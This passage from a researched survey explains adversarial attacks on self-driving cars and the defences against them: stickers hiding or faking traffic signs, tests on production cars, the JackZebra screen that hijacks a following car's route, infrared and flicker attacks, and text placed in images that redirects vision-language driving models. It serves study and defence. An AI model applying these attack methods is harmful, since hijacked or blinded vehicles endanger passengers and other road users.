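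The tracker explains most of the difference between the model's errors and the car's behaviour. It processed 20 frames per second and dropped a sign only after 40 consecutive frames without a detection, or two seconds. If frames were independent, an attack that hid the sign in 90% of them would hide it in 40 consecutive frames with a probability of 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. At 98%, the probability would be 45%. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate by Jia and colleagues that even a 98% success rate may be too low to affect tracking.

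The two-second memory also helps to explain why speed mattered. The simulated planner braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, so a car at 10 mph needed about 3 metres to stop. It covered 9 metres in two seconds, so the detector had to miss the sign continuously from about 12 metres away for the tracker to drop it in time. ShapeShifter was strongest at roughly that range. At 20 mph, the car needed 12 metres to stop and covered 18 in two seconds, so the misses had to begin about 30 metres away. Over that distance, the detector still found the sign in nearly a third of frames.

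Even at 10 mph, one of the three versions of the driving software stopped for the ShapeShifter sign. It was probably the version that also took the sign's position from a stored map.

The SIB result is less certain than the others. Shen and colleagues could not reproduce the attack at its published strength, so they made the simulated detector miss signs at the published rates for each distance. If they drew each miss independently, the simulation would have had fewer long runs of misses than a real attack, where misses probably cluster. For ShapeShifter, they compared the simulation with 20 real drives past a printed sign. The detector's confidence rose and fell similarly in both, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the comparison did not cover braking.

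### Four production cars

Researchers choose the settings of a simulated tracker. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) instead tested the sign readers that carmakers sell. They borrowed or rented four of these five models from 2023 or 2024: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they did not reveal which model they left out or which results belong to which car.

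One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and C2 recognised both, which gave the researchers five functions to attack. They used three methods of hiding a sign with stickers, RP2, SIB and FTE ("Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles"), and designed each against two freely available detectors, making 30 combinations of method, detector and function. These were the only hiding attacks of this kind that had already transferred between models in physical tests, and FTE's designers had also reported success against one unidentified production car. Nobody had released the code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. On the original test set-ups, the rebuilt attacks came within 3 percentage points of the published success rates or exceeded them.

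The researchers tested the cars on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons, driving past each sign three times at 5 mph, the site's speed limit. Production cars do not show what their detector has found in each frame. All three cars that read speed limits, for instance, displayed a new limit only when they were halfway past the sign, where the limit begins to apply. Wang and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful if the display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars recognised all the unaltered signs.

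| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed in all three runs. In the other two, both involving C2's stop-sign function, it succeeded in all three. No attack succeeded against the same car's speed-limit function.

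The overall success rate of 6.67% therefore doesn't match the rate for any individual car. An attacker who put one of the two successful patterns on a stop sign might fool C2 every time it passed but never fool the other cars. Results on research models were also a poor predictor of which attack would work on a production car. RP2 fooled one despite having the weakest transfer in its original paper. FTE had the strongest transfer but didn't fool any.

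With only three runs per combination, each combination's success rate is very uncertain. A true success rate of 37% would still produce three successes out of three about one time in 20, and a true rate of 63% would produce three failures equally often. Wang and colleagues reply that each run already contains many chances for the detector to find the sign. The low overall success rate is more certain than the result for any one combination. If the 28 failed combinations had each worked 10% of the time, the chance of 84 failures in 84 runs would be about 1 in 7,000.

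They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all sales of five brands, although they tested one model from each of four brands. "At least" is too strong, because the estimate is based on the assumption that every car of a brand uses the same system.

The researchers could not establish why C2 was so vulnerable. They suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that production cars may use older models because new designs take years to reach the market. The test also did not measure braking, because people drove the cars and the researchers recorded only what the display showed.

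### A car that remembers signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars kept signs in memory longer than an ordinary tracker would. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had stood.

Three of the four cars still behaved as though the sign were there. C2 kept showing the stop sign until it had passed the sign's location, and the cars that read speed limits displayed the new limit when they reached that location. This happened in every run, even after a minute, whereas object trackers typically drop a missing object within three seconds. Wang and colleagues call this "spatial memorization" because the car drops the sign after passing a place rather than after a set time.

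This kind of memory makes hiding attacks harder, because the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign. It also makes appearing attacks easier, because the attacker has to make the car detect a false sign only once.

Suppose a car has 20 chances to detect a stop sign and remembers it after a single detection. An attack that hides the sign with 90% success each time works on the whole approach with a probability of

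0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

An attack that makes a false sign appear with only 10% success each time works with a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%.

| Chances to detect | Hiding attack, 90% success each time | Appearing attack, 10% success each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

These figures assume that the chances are independent, which they rarely are. Successive frames show nearly the same view in nearly the same light, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. If all 20 chances turned out the same way, the hiding attack would still succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. Real results should fall between the first and last rows of the table.

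A slower car has more chances to detect a hidden sign. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The rooftop test therefore gave the cars far more chances than an ordinary approach would, and some of the attacks that failed there might do better in traffic.

Wang and colleagues also point to memory as a major reason for the low success rate on production cars. The results for individual cars support this only partly. The attacks defeated only C2's stop-sign function, which had a memory, while the car without a memory resisted all of them. The patterns must have hidden the sign from C2 during the entire approach, so it had no detection to remember. Some of the other attacks may have failed because they did not transfer to the car's detector.

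#### The researchers' own metric

To estimate the effect of memory without buying cars, Wang and colleagues divide the approach to a sign into *n* stretches of road and measure the attack's success rate *f*ᵢ in each. They then calculate how many separate chances the car has to memorise the sign:

*m* = *d* / (*v* × *t*).

Here *d* is the distance at which the model normally starts to detect the sign, *v* is the car's speed, and *t* is the shortest time in which it can memorise a sign. Their estimates of system-level success are

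hiding: *f*₁^(*m*/*n*) × *f*₂^(*m*/*n*) × … × *f*ₙ^(*m*/*n*)

appearing: 1 − (1 − *f*₁)^(*m*/*n*) × (1 − *f*₂)^(*m*/*n*) × … × (1 − *f*ₙ)^(*m*/*n*).

If the success rate is the same in every stretch, these formulas reduce to the calculations in the example above. They also treat the chances as independent. The researchers consider two to five chances realistic at normal speeds. If an attack succeeds half the time and the car has five chances, a hiding attack works in 3.1% of approaches and an appearing attack works in 96.9%.

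They then printed the attacks, tested them outdoors on research models, and compared the average success rate per frame with the new estimate. The attacker had white-box access to the models in these tests.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success with sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Averaging across distances obscures this drop, which matters because a car that remembers the signs it has detected can still respond to one it detects only at close range. When the attacks had to transfer to six other models, their average success rate fell from 39.1% per frame to an estimated 12.6%.

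For false signs, the estimate rose instead. Measured per frame with white-box access, SIB's hiding attack looked about three times as effective as its appearing attack. With memory included, the appearing attack's success rate was 87.6% and the hiding attack's was 45.1%. The appearing attack's rate was still 64.2% when it was transferred to other models.

The estimates depend heavily on *t*, which the researchers know only to be one second or less. They averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. For SIB's hiding attack at 30 mph, their formula gives about 70% if the car needs one second to memorise a sign, and less than 0.1% if it needs 0.05 seconds. The 45.1% figure averages very different possibilities, and the ranking of the attacks is more reliable than the exact percentages.

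Nobody in this study showed the production cars a false sign, so the prediction that appearing attacks should work well on them rests on the formula. Two production cars did display the false signs on Ma and colleagues' posters, which is some evidence for the prediction. In the memory test, the cars also remembered a sign for a minute while their cameras faced the empty spot where it had been. A car of this kind might therefore remember the stop sign flashed in a television advertisement after the picture had changed. However, the advertisement showed its sign for only half a second, and the shortest display in the memory test was one second.

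#### When the sign gets the wrong label

The effect of memory is less predictable when a sign is mislabelled. If a car keeps its first reading, the attacker has to succeed while the sign is still far away. If later readings replace earlier ones, the speed limit the car uses depends on its last reading before it passes the sign. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow. An attack that keeps the same wrong label from frame to frame, as GhostStripe is designed to do, would work under either rule.

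Mislabelling has succeeded against at least one production system. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed-limit signs with grey marks that resemble wear or sun damage. They designed the marks against their own classifiers, without access to the car's software, so they expected fewer than 5% of the signs to fool the car. They report that the printed signs consistently fooled its sign reader in drive-by tests. This result need not contradict the failures on the rooftop, since the attacks had different aims and the cars were years apart.

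### Steering a car along a chosen route

To hide a sign, an attacker has to complete one task before the car passes. Steering a car to a destination requires many successes, but the attacker may be able to correct failures along the way. Sun and colleagues designed JackZebra, the attack that uses a screen on a lead vehicle, around such corrections.

Before the drive, they prepare a small set of patterns, each meant to make the driving model steer in a particular direction. To make a pattern *δ* hold up in different surroundings, they set two searches against each other:

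minimise over *δ* the maximum over *c* of *L*(*f*(*x*, *δ*, *c*), *t*).

Here *x* is a recorded road scene, *f* is the driving model, *t* is the path the attacker wants, and *L* measures how far the model's path is from *t*. One search changes *c*, the background and navigation signals, to make the pattern less effective, while the other improves the pattern until it works despite those changes.

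During the drive, a camera on the lead vehicle watches the victim behind it. The system estimates how far the victim is from the attacker's route and which way it is pointing, then calculates

steering correction = −*k*₁ × sideways distance − *k*₂ × heading error,

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly it reacts to each error. If the victim is too far to the left and still heading left, both terms call for a pattern that steers it right. At red lights and stop signs, the attacker turns the pattern off so that the victim obeys the signal by itself.

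Sun and colleagues tested two end-to-end models, SimLingo and TCP, in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. SimLingo is the vision-language-action model described earlier, and TCP is an older, smaller network. The researchers had access to the models' weights, but not to the models' outputs or planned routes during the drive. A hijack counted as successful if the victim came within a few metres of the attacker's chosen destination.

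| Junctions on the route | SimLingo hijacked | TCP hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All routes | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

Individual patterns were less reliable than these totals suggest. After a change of pattern, SimLingo's steering moved in the intended direction only 73.3% of the time, and TCP's 77.9%. The attack still reached its destination on 87% of routes because the next pattern could correct for one that failed. A single failure to hide a sign defeats a hiding attack on a car that remembers signs, but JackZebra can recover from a failure as long as the victim stays behind the lead vehicle.

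Recovery has limits, and success fell as the routes grew longer. A success rate of 10 in 13 on routes with three junctions works out to about 92% per junction. If that rate held and the junctions were independent, the attacker would get a car through ten junctions about 42% of the time. Sun and colleagues attribute most failures to things like red lights that separated the vehicles, narrow roads and simulator software crashes. An attacker in real traffic would also face red lights and narrow roads.

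Sun and colleagues report no run in which the lead vehicle showed a blank screen, so the simulation does not separate the effect of the patterns from that of the vehicle carrying them. A model that has learned to follow the car ahead might sometimes go the wrong way even without a pattern.

The weather tests used one route, and the victim followed all of it in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. Two failures came in heavy rain, which blurred the pattern, and one came at a cloudy sunset, when low sunlight reflected off the lead vehicle and changed the pattern's colours. Heavier traffic made no difference on that route.

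A passenger in the simulated cars would have had few obvious signs that the car had been hijacked. The hijacked cars ran no red lights. They also braked hard less often than the same model driving the same routes normally, though that is a low standard because the normal drives averaged 97 hard brakes each. At two of five stop signs, the hijacked car stopped behind the lead vehicle but did not stop again at the line.

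#### From the simulator to a model car

Patterns designed against one version of TCP also worked on two others, which completed between 79% and 100% of the attacker's route in tests on four routes each. All the versions use the same type of image-processing network, so the test resembles an attack on a car after a software update more than an attack on an unknown make.

The physical test used a small model car indoors, with a phone as the lead vehicle's screen. TCP steered the car, always with the instruction to go straight. In one room, the average steering angle was 1.4 degrees to the right without a pattern, 20.5 degrees to the left with the "left" pattern, and 13.1 degrees to the right with the "right" pattern. In a second room, the "right" pattern produced an average of 10 degrees.

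The paper's abstract mentions simulated and real-world hijacks that end where the attacker chooses, but this test had no destination. The test shows that a displayed pattern can turn a real vehicle's wheels in the intended direction. The lead vehicle showed a fixed sequence of patterns, so the test did not include the feedback that made the simulated attack succeed.

### Small robots with nothing to absorb an error

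*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports tests in which small wheeled robots drove themselves at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network used images from one camera to choose a point on the road, and a simple controller steered towards it. The robots had no second sensor to check the camera against, so an error in the network's output directly affected the steering.

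Each run consisted of five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. The researchers repeated each attack ten times and measured how far the steering command moved from its normal value, in the robot's own steering units.

| Attack | What the attacker has to reach | Steering deviation | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model's output | The robot's software | 0.72 | 0.3% |
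| Adding optimised noise to the image | The robot's software | 0.42 | 68.5% |
| Projecting false lane lines | The road surface | 0.27 | 4.0% |
| Dropping camera frames | The robot's software | Below 0.1 | 74.8% |

Three of these attacks assume an intruder who already has access to the vehicle's computer. Only the projected lane lines reached the model through the scene, and they changed the steering less than half as much as replacing the output did. The drop in frame rate under optimised noise is partly an artefact of the experiment, because the robot's own processor had to calculate the noise while driving.

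Dropping frames hardly changed the steering, but the robots' low speed may explain that. If a camera that records 30 frames per second loses three quarters of them, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels about 27 centimetres between frames. A car at 50 km/h would travel almost 2 metres. The robots' steering errors also can't be used directly to predict lane departures by a car, which has more momentum and often more sensors.

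### Has anyone done this on a public road?

None of these experiments involved an unsuspecting driver. Wang and colleagues kept their signs out of sight of public roads and told the manufacturers what they had found. Shen and colleagues reserved a dead-end road for their printed stop sign. Researchers also controlled both the attack and the vehicle in the demonstrations where a Tesla stopped for a television advertisement and cars displayed false speed limits.

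People have deliberately interfered with automated cars on public streets, most visibly in the traffic-cone protests of 2023. The protests show that some people are willing to disrupt these vehicles, but the protesters acted in plain view and did not rely on the cars misreading the road.

No one attacked the Teslas that misread a Burger King sign and the moon. These mistakes are evidence that driving systems make semantic errors outside the laboratory, but not that anyone has exploited such errors.

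A malicious attack, in the strict sense, would involve someone using a hidden signal or a misleading pattern against another person's car on a public road. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues (2026) cite such a case. Sun and colleagues illustrate the danger with two hypothetical targets, a taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city and a van carrying cash.

The results on production cars suggest one reason for the lack of known cases. An attacker who doesn't know which car will come past would usually fail, whereas covering the stop sign with a bag doesn't require that knowledge. An attack may also have happened without anyone recognising it, because a car that brakes for no visible reason looks faulty.

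## Which defences work against which kind of attack?

A filter that blocks infrared light from a camera can stop an infrared attack on a traffic sign because it removes a difference between what the camera and the eye detect. It doesn't stop an attack that uses a sticker, which is visible to both. To defend against stickers, engineers have to change how the model interprets them or give the car a second source of information.

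### Bringing the camera closer to the eye

Kühr and colleagues tested an infrared filter against their own rotating-blade attack, using the same type of image sensor with and without the filter. Two sign classifiers misread every image taken without the filter but correctly read every image taken with it, the latter with an average confidence of about 93%. The filter removes the pattern before any model processes the image, so it should protect any classifier and also work against other infrared attacks. It would not stop the flickering lamp, which uses visible light.

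The main drawback of filters is poorer vision in low light, and manufacturers cannot easily add them to cars already sold. Zimmer and colleagues point out that Tesla alone sold more than 600,000 electric cars in the United States in 2023, each with numerous cameras. They also tried covering the sign with film that absorbs infrared, but the film made the sign considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light. A car could carry one camera with a filter and one without, and flag any sign that looks different in the two, but neither group tested this.

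A manufacturer could counter the flickering lamp by using a camera with a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once and so records at most a change in the brightness or tint of the whole frame. The camera could instead expose its rows in random order, which scatters the stripes and should remove most of their effect, since random stripes hardly affected the classifier. The GhostStripe team suggests both changes but tested neither, and both would make cameras more expensive.

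A longer exposure needs no new hardware, but it blurs moving objects. An exposure of 1/250 of a second defeated GhostStripe's targeted attack in the laboratory. In that time, a car crossing the road at 50 km/h moves 5.6 centimetres. At a distance of 10 metres, with the 1,000-pixel focal length of the earlier examples, this blurs its image by almost 6 pixels. A longer exposure that resists the lamp would also make a camera more vulnerable to the rotating-blade attack, which depends on a long exposure, unless the camera had an infrared filter too.

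#### Detecting infrared in software

Where a filter is impractical, software can look for traces of infrared light in the image. The detector built by Kühr and colleagues looks for very bright areas surrounded by more strong red and blue than green, the colour cast that infrared leaves on their sensor. In a test on more than 180,000 images, it wrongly flagged two of about 27,000 clean ones and caught between 55% and 99% of the attacked ones, depending on the set-up. In the night tests, which match the conditions this attack needs, it caught 89% of the attacked images of a speed-limit sign and 99% of those of a stop sign. Other sensors have different colour casts, so each would need its own version of the detector.

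Zimmer and colleagues took a different approach, based on the many small squares in their own infrared pattern. A general-purpose network divides the image of the sign into separate shapes, and the detector flags the sign if there are more shapes than a set threshold. They report F1 scores of up to 99%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that were really attacked, with recall, the share of attacked images that the detector flagged:

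F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This score is inflated because attacked images far outnumbered clean ones. A detector that flagged every image would have perfect recall and fairly high precision.

| Test | Clean and attacked images | Attacked images missed | Clean images flagged | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary camera | 54 and 400 | 2.1% | 0% | 99% | 94% |
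| Moving car | 476 and 1,158 | 25.3% | 3.4% | 85% | 83% |

The detector worked very well with a stationary camera but missed a quarter of the attacked images from a moving car, probably because distant signs were too small to divide into shapes reliably. Zimmer and colleagues chose a different threshold for each test, 22 shapes and 9, using the same images they measured the results on. A car would need a threshold that works on new images at every distance. Zimmer and colleagues did not report testing the detector against an attacker who stays below the threshold by using fewer, larger squares.

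### Training a model to resist patterns

Most sensor-level attacks also need a pattern that the model is sensitive to, so a defence against stickers may help against invisible light as well. The best-known defence of this kind is adversarial training. During training, the engineer repeatedly attacks the model and teaches it the correct answers for the altered images. For a model with parameters *θ*, the aim is to

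minimise over *θ* the average of [the maximum over *δ* of *J*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*)].

The inner search finds the allowed change *δ* that causes the largest error on image *x*, and the outer search adjusts the model to reduce that error. If the inner search takes ten steps, training needs roughly ten times as much computation. The model learns to resist only the kinds of change the engineer allowed. Training on faint noise, for example, gives little reason to expect resistance to a shadow.

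Zimmer and colleagues compared adversarial training with two kinds of smoothing, which blend each pixel with others to weaken a pattern. They tested all three defences digitally against their infrared attack in near darkness, where the attack is strongest.

| Defence | Clean signs read correctly | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial training | 98.7% | 62.9% |
| Smoothing with nearby pixels | 96.6% | 61.8% |
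| Smoothing with a larger area | 95.4% | 67.7% |

All three reduced the attack's success rate by about a third, but it still worked more than half the time. Smoothing with the larger area also raised the share of clean signs that the classifier misread from 1.2% to 4.6%.

### Cleaning the image first

One defence is to clean an image, for example by smoothing it, before the model processes it. Wang and colleagues tested three cleaning methods on the mapping model they had attacked with MIRAGE, which uses realistic changes such as shadows and wet patches. JPEG compression discards fine detail. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. DiffPure adds some noise to the image and uses a diffusion model to turn the result back into a likely picture.

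The researchers counted how many road boundaries the mapping model detected in each scene. If an attack reduces the count from 8 to 3 and cleaning raises it to 7, cleaning has recovered 4 of the 5 lost detections, or 80%.

| Attack | Boundaries before attack | Boundaries under attack | Recovered by JPEG | Recovered by median filter | Recovered by DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 8.14 | 2.28 | 54.1% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
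| Roadside patch | 8.14 | 6.58 | 66.0% | 86.5% | 84.0% |
| MIRAGE | 8.14 | 3.44 | 19.4% | 35.7% | 32.6% |

A median filter replaces the centre pixel of a three-by-three block with the middle of the nine values in order of brightness. If noise has raised the centre pixel to 160 while the other eight are at 100, the filter restores it to 100. If a shadow has darkened all nine to 60, the filter returns 60. It cannot detect that the road was once brighter, and real shadows do darken roads.

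DiffPure covers a broader range of abnormalities but has the same weakness. It makes an image more like the ones its diffusion model was trained on. MIRAGE's images come from a diffusion model trained on real driving scenes, so they already resemble those training images, and DiffPure should change them little.

DiffPure did better when MIRAGE added false boundaries. It removed about three quarters of them, while the median filter removed about a third and JPEG compression less than a tenth. Wang and colleagues suggest that DiffPure smooths away the line-like features that the model mistakes for a road edge but leaves the shading that hides real ones. No method worked well against both added and hidden boundaries.

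The comparison does not include unaltered images passed through the same filters, so it does not measure how much filtering harms normal driving. The researchers also did not redesign the pixel noise to survive the filters. An attacker who knows about a filter can include it in the search for a pattern, so the 80% recovery may not hold against such an attacker.

#### When unnatural input is the wrong thing to look for

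Detectors that reject suspicious images have the same problem as cleaning. A detector that looks for unnatural input rejects an image when the probability that ordinary driving would produce one like it falls below some threshold. Speckled noise makes that probability very small, but a plausible shadow barely lowers it. A threshold high enough to reject the shadow would also reject many real images of roads on sunny afternoons.

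This trade-off can be severe, as tests of DiffSign show. DiffSign produces posters that people see as painted pictures but a detector classifies as stop signs. The DiffSign team tested three defences that search an image for adversarial patches. With NAPGuard, the attack still succeeded in 83% of cases, about the same as with no defence, while the sign detector still found 97% of genuine signs. With SAC, the attack succeeded in 58% of cases. NutNet reduced the success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs, so a car using NutNet would resist false stop signs mainly because it failed to recognise stop signs at all.

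Checking an image's meaning is more promising, because a person who looks at a DiffSign poster sees a painted ghost rather than a stop sign. ContraNet compares what an image appears to show with the model's label and raises an alarm if they conflict. In the DiffSign team's tests, it caught the posters without text but missed those with text, even text that people might not be able to read. The team thinks ContraNet relies heavily on lettering, so text-like marks were enough to make a poster seem consistent with "stop sign". The team gives examples of these failures but no failure rate.

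One proposed defence is to make the sign detector pay more attention to lettering, as people do. If the detector required the word "STOP", an attacker would have to put the word on the poster, and more people would mistake the poster for a real sign. This would turn some semantic-level attacks into ordinary forgery, which misleads both people and cars. The defence would not help against a genuine picture of a stop sign in an advertisement.

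### A guarantee against small patches

All these defences come with measured success rates, which a new attack may change. A certified defence instead gives a mathematical guarantee for certain images, provided that the attacker stays within stated limits. PatchCleanser, published in 2022, protects image classifiers against a patch of limited size. It works in two steps:

1. It covers part of the image with a blank mask and classifies the rest, then repeats this with the mask in different places. The positions overlap so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is.
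2. If all the masked copies receive the same label, PatchCleanser accepts it. If one copy receives a different label, its mask may have covered the patch. PatchCleanser then adds a second mask to that copy in every position and accepts its label if the label never changes.

If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch that fits under one mask can change PatchCleanser's final answer. On ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, this guarantee held for 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image.

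Traffic signs fit these conditions poorly. As Zimmer and colleagues point out, a mask over one digit of a speed limit can make the limit impossible to determine, even if nobody has tampered with the sign. Their infrared pattern covers the whole sign, so a mask large enough to hide the pattern would hide the sign too. The same applies to stickers spread across a stop sign. The guarantee also applies only to one label for one image, so it does not cover the path an end-to-end model will plan.

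### Checking a picture against its surroundings

Cleaning and masking do not help against a phantom, because the model correctly recognises what the picture shows. The car needs evidence of whether the object is physically present and whether it applies to traffic.

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, who made a Tesla brake for a projected pedestrian, also built a detector for such projected images, or phantoms. It uses one camera and four small networks. The first network checks whether the object fits its surroundings, and the second checks whether its surface looks right, since a projected sign may show the bark or bricks behind it. The third checks for unusual brightness, and the fourth for depth. Another model combines their outputs. In the researchers' tests, the detector caught 99.4% of phantoms without flagging any real objects.

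The four checks do not all apply to every phantom. A depth check should expose a projected pedestrian but not a stop sign in a printed advertisement, and a lighting check may also miss the printed sign if it is evenly lit. Its context is the best evidence that it is not a real traffic sign. An attacker could weaken that evidence by cutting out the sign and mounting it on a pole, but drivers might then obey it too.

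A map can provide further context, which protects against hiding attacks better than against appearing attacks. If the map records a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even when an attacker has hidden the sign from its camera. False signs are harder to reject, because a sign missing from the map may be new or temporary. Zimmer and colleagues note that map data is often missing or out of date for new roads, indoor sites and roadworks. They also expect that a car whose camera reads 20 km/h where the map records 80 will probably brake. Braking would be cautious, but it would let the attacker slow the car unnecessarily. Maps are also expensive to build and keep current.

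### Keeping words in the scene apart from orders

For VLMs that read signs, the simplest defence is to tell the model that text in the image is information, not an instruction. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tests this defence on three recent general-purpose models. It also tests lowering the image quality and using a separate text reader to remove suspected commands. The attack places instructions in an image. Without any defence, it succeeded in 47% of cases on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and in 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the defences brought the rate close to zero on all three models.

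The images in those tests did not show roads, and the researchers had designed them against undefended models. An attacker who knew which defence to expect might do better.

*Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of VLMs in wearable devices, proposes TaCo-Guard, a filter that masks only suspicious text before the model processes the image. Its reported results suggest that removing high-risk text disrupts the attack. On a road, the filter would have to distinguish an instruction planted by an attacker, such as "proceed", from the same instruction displayed by a flagger.

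CHAI, which used printed signs to change GPT-4o's driving decisions, considers requiring proof that an instruction comes from an authorised source. This could work in a home, where a device knows who lives there, but not on a public street, where a car has to obey strangers. The paper concludes that the model has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation. A separate planner can make part of that judgement by refusing to drive into an obstacle, but it would probably allow an unnecessary stop.

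Few defences have been built for driving models, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues describe them as largely unexplored for vision-language-action models. Their own defence repairs corrupted text instructions by removing odd characters and replacing misspelled words with the nearest entry in a small vocabulary, so "Tunr lfet" would become "turn left". It adds almost no delay, and they report that it significantly reduced attacks on both the path and the written reasoning. However, it repairs only the text input and leaves words on a roadside sign unchanged. *NutVLM* (2026) proposes a broader framework for driving VLMs that adapts to different attacks.

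### A second sensor

Most of the defences so far suit one kind of attack. Combining a camera with LiDAR seems more general, because an attacker then has to deal with two sensors that measure different things. How much this helps depends on what the car does when the sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker can fool each sensor 30% of the time, and the two successes are independent. The attack then succeeds 9% of the time if it has to fool both sensors, but 51% of the time if fooling either one is enough.

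| Rule for reacting to an object | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| React if either sensor reports it | 9% | 51% |
| React only if both sensors report it | 51% | 9% |

A cautious manufacturer would choose the first rule, which makes the car harder for an attacker to blind but easier to stop. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian behaved much as a car following this rule would.

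LiDAR also reveals little about what signs and road markings mean. It can confirm that a sign-shaped board exists but usually cannot read the speed limit on it. It can show that a patch of road is flat, but that does not establish whether the marks on it are lane lines. Sensor fusion therefore works better against attacks that change whether an object seems to be there than against attacks that change what a surface means.

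Even for objects, the camera and LiDAR may fail together. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed the shape of ordinary objects such as traffic cones. Shape affects both the pixels in the camera image and the points in the LiDAR scan, so one altered object could mislead both models. The researchers knew the details of those models and made the combined system miss the object in more than 90% of cases. In simulation, a car with industry-grade software hit it every time. They also 3D-printed such objects and recorded them with real sensors.

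A driver would see the object as a slightly misshapen cone and avoid it like any other. It is therefore a semantic-level attack, and this kind of fusion did not stop it. Fusion is still useful, because the attacker needed a solid object and knowledge of both models, which is much more than a sticker requires. However, the result rules out the simple assumption that errors in different sensors are independent.

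### Consistency over time

Another general defence compares successive frames. A real sign keeps its label as the car approaches, and its image grows at a rate that matches the car's speed. If the label jumps between "stop" and "speed limit 80", something is probably wrong. This check works against attacks that succeed only from certain angles or distances, including many that exploit a flaw in a single model.

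Attackers who want to affect the car's driving already try to avoid such jumps. In one drive past a sign under infrared attack, the classifier gave the label Zimmer and colleagues had chosen in 162 of 163 frames. They argue that a consistency check would therefore have little effect. But that drive was among their best results. In some other moving tests, the attack succeeded in only 80% to 85% of frames, so roughly one frame in five to seven would have disagreed with the rest. A consistency check might well detect that if the model normally makes errors much less often.

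Other checks test whether an object moves like the thing it has been classified as. A "pedestrian" travelling at 60 km/h is probably a misidentified car. These checks don't help with signs, which never move. Ju and colleagues also designed their vehicle camouflage to get past this kind of check, by making the vehicle's apparent position drift steadily, as it would in an ordinary lane change.

Checking for consistency over time can expose unstable errors, but not a model's stable misinterpretation of a phantom sign on a poster or a box beside the road.

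### What can a supervising driver add?

The driver is a second observer who makes different errors from the car, and sensor fusion aims to get the same benefit by combining different sensors. But if the road looks normal, the driver may have no warning until the car drives incorrectly.

A driver may have little time to step in when a car misses a stop sign. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, has to start about 28 metres before the line. A driver who brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, can wait until about 14 metres. The car travels between these points in about one second. Sato and colleagues allow 2.5 seconds for a reaction, so a driver who reacts only after noticing that the car has not slowed down will probably be too late. A driver who has already seen the sign and has a foot over the brake could still stop in time.

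The dirty road patch leaves the driver about as little time, and most people in the take-over survey would not have intervened before it took effect. If the car brakes needlessly, the driver can press the accelerator, but the vehicle behind may have to react first. Supervision is more useful against slower errors, such as a false speed limit that makes the car gradually speed up.

A display of what the car has detected could warn the driver earlier. If the dashboard shows "80" at a stop sign, the driver can notice the mistake before the car acts on it, but only by looking at the dashboard at the right moment.

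Remote operators of robotaxis work from the car's camera images, so they could notice the stripes a flickering lamp creates in them, as an investigator could. But an operator who joins only when the car requests help may never see a successful attack, because a model that is confidently wrong is unlikely to trigger a request.

### What do makers have to test?

Two international standards divide the problem according to its cause. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. A typical case is a camera that misses a lane line in low sun. Under the standard, manufacturers should look for conditions that trigger such errors, test the known ones, and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats.

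ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), a cybersecurity standard, requires manufacturers to identify what an attacker might target, how an attack could happen, how much harm it could cause and how feasible it is. They must then decide how to treat each risk. The standard does not list particular attacks that a car must withstand.

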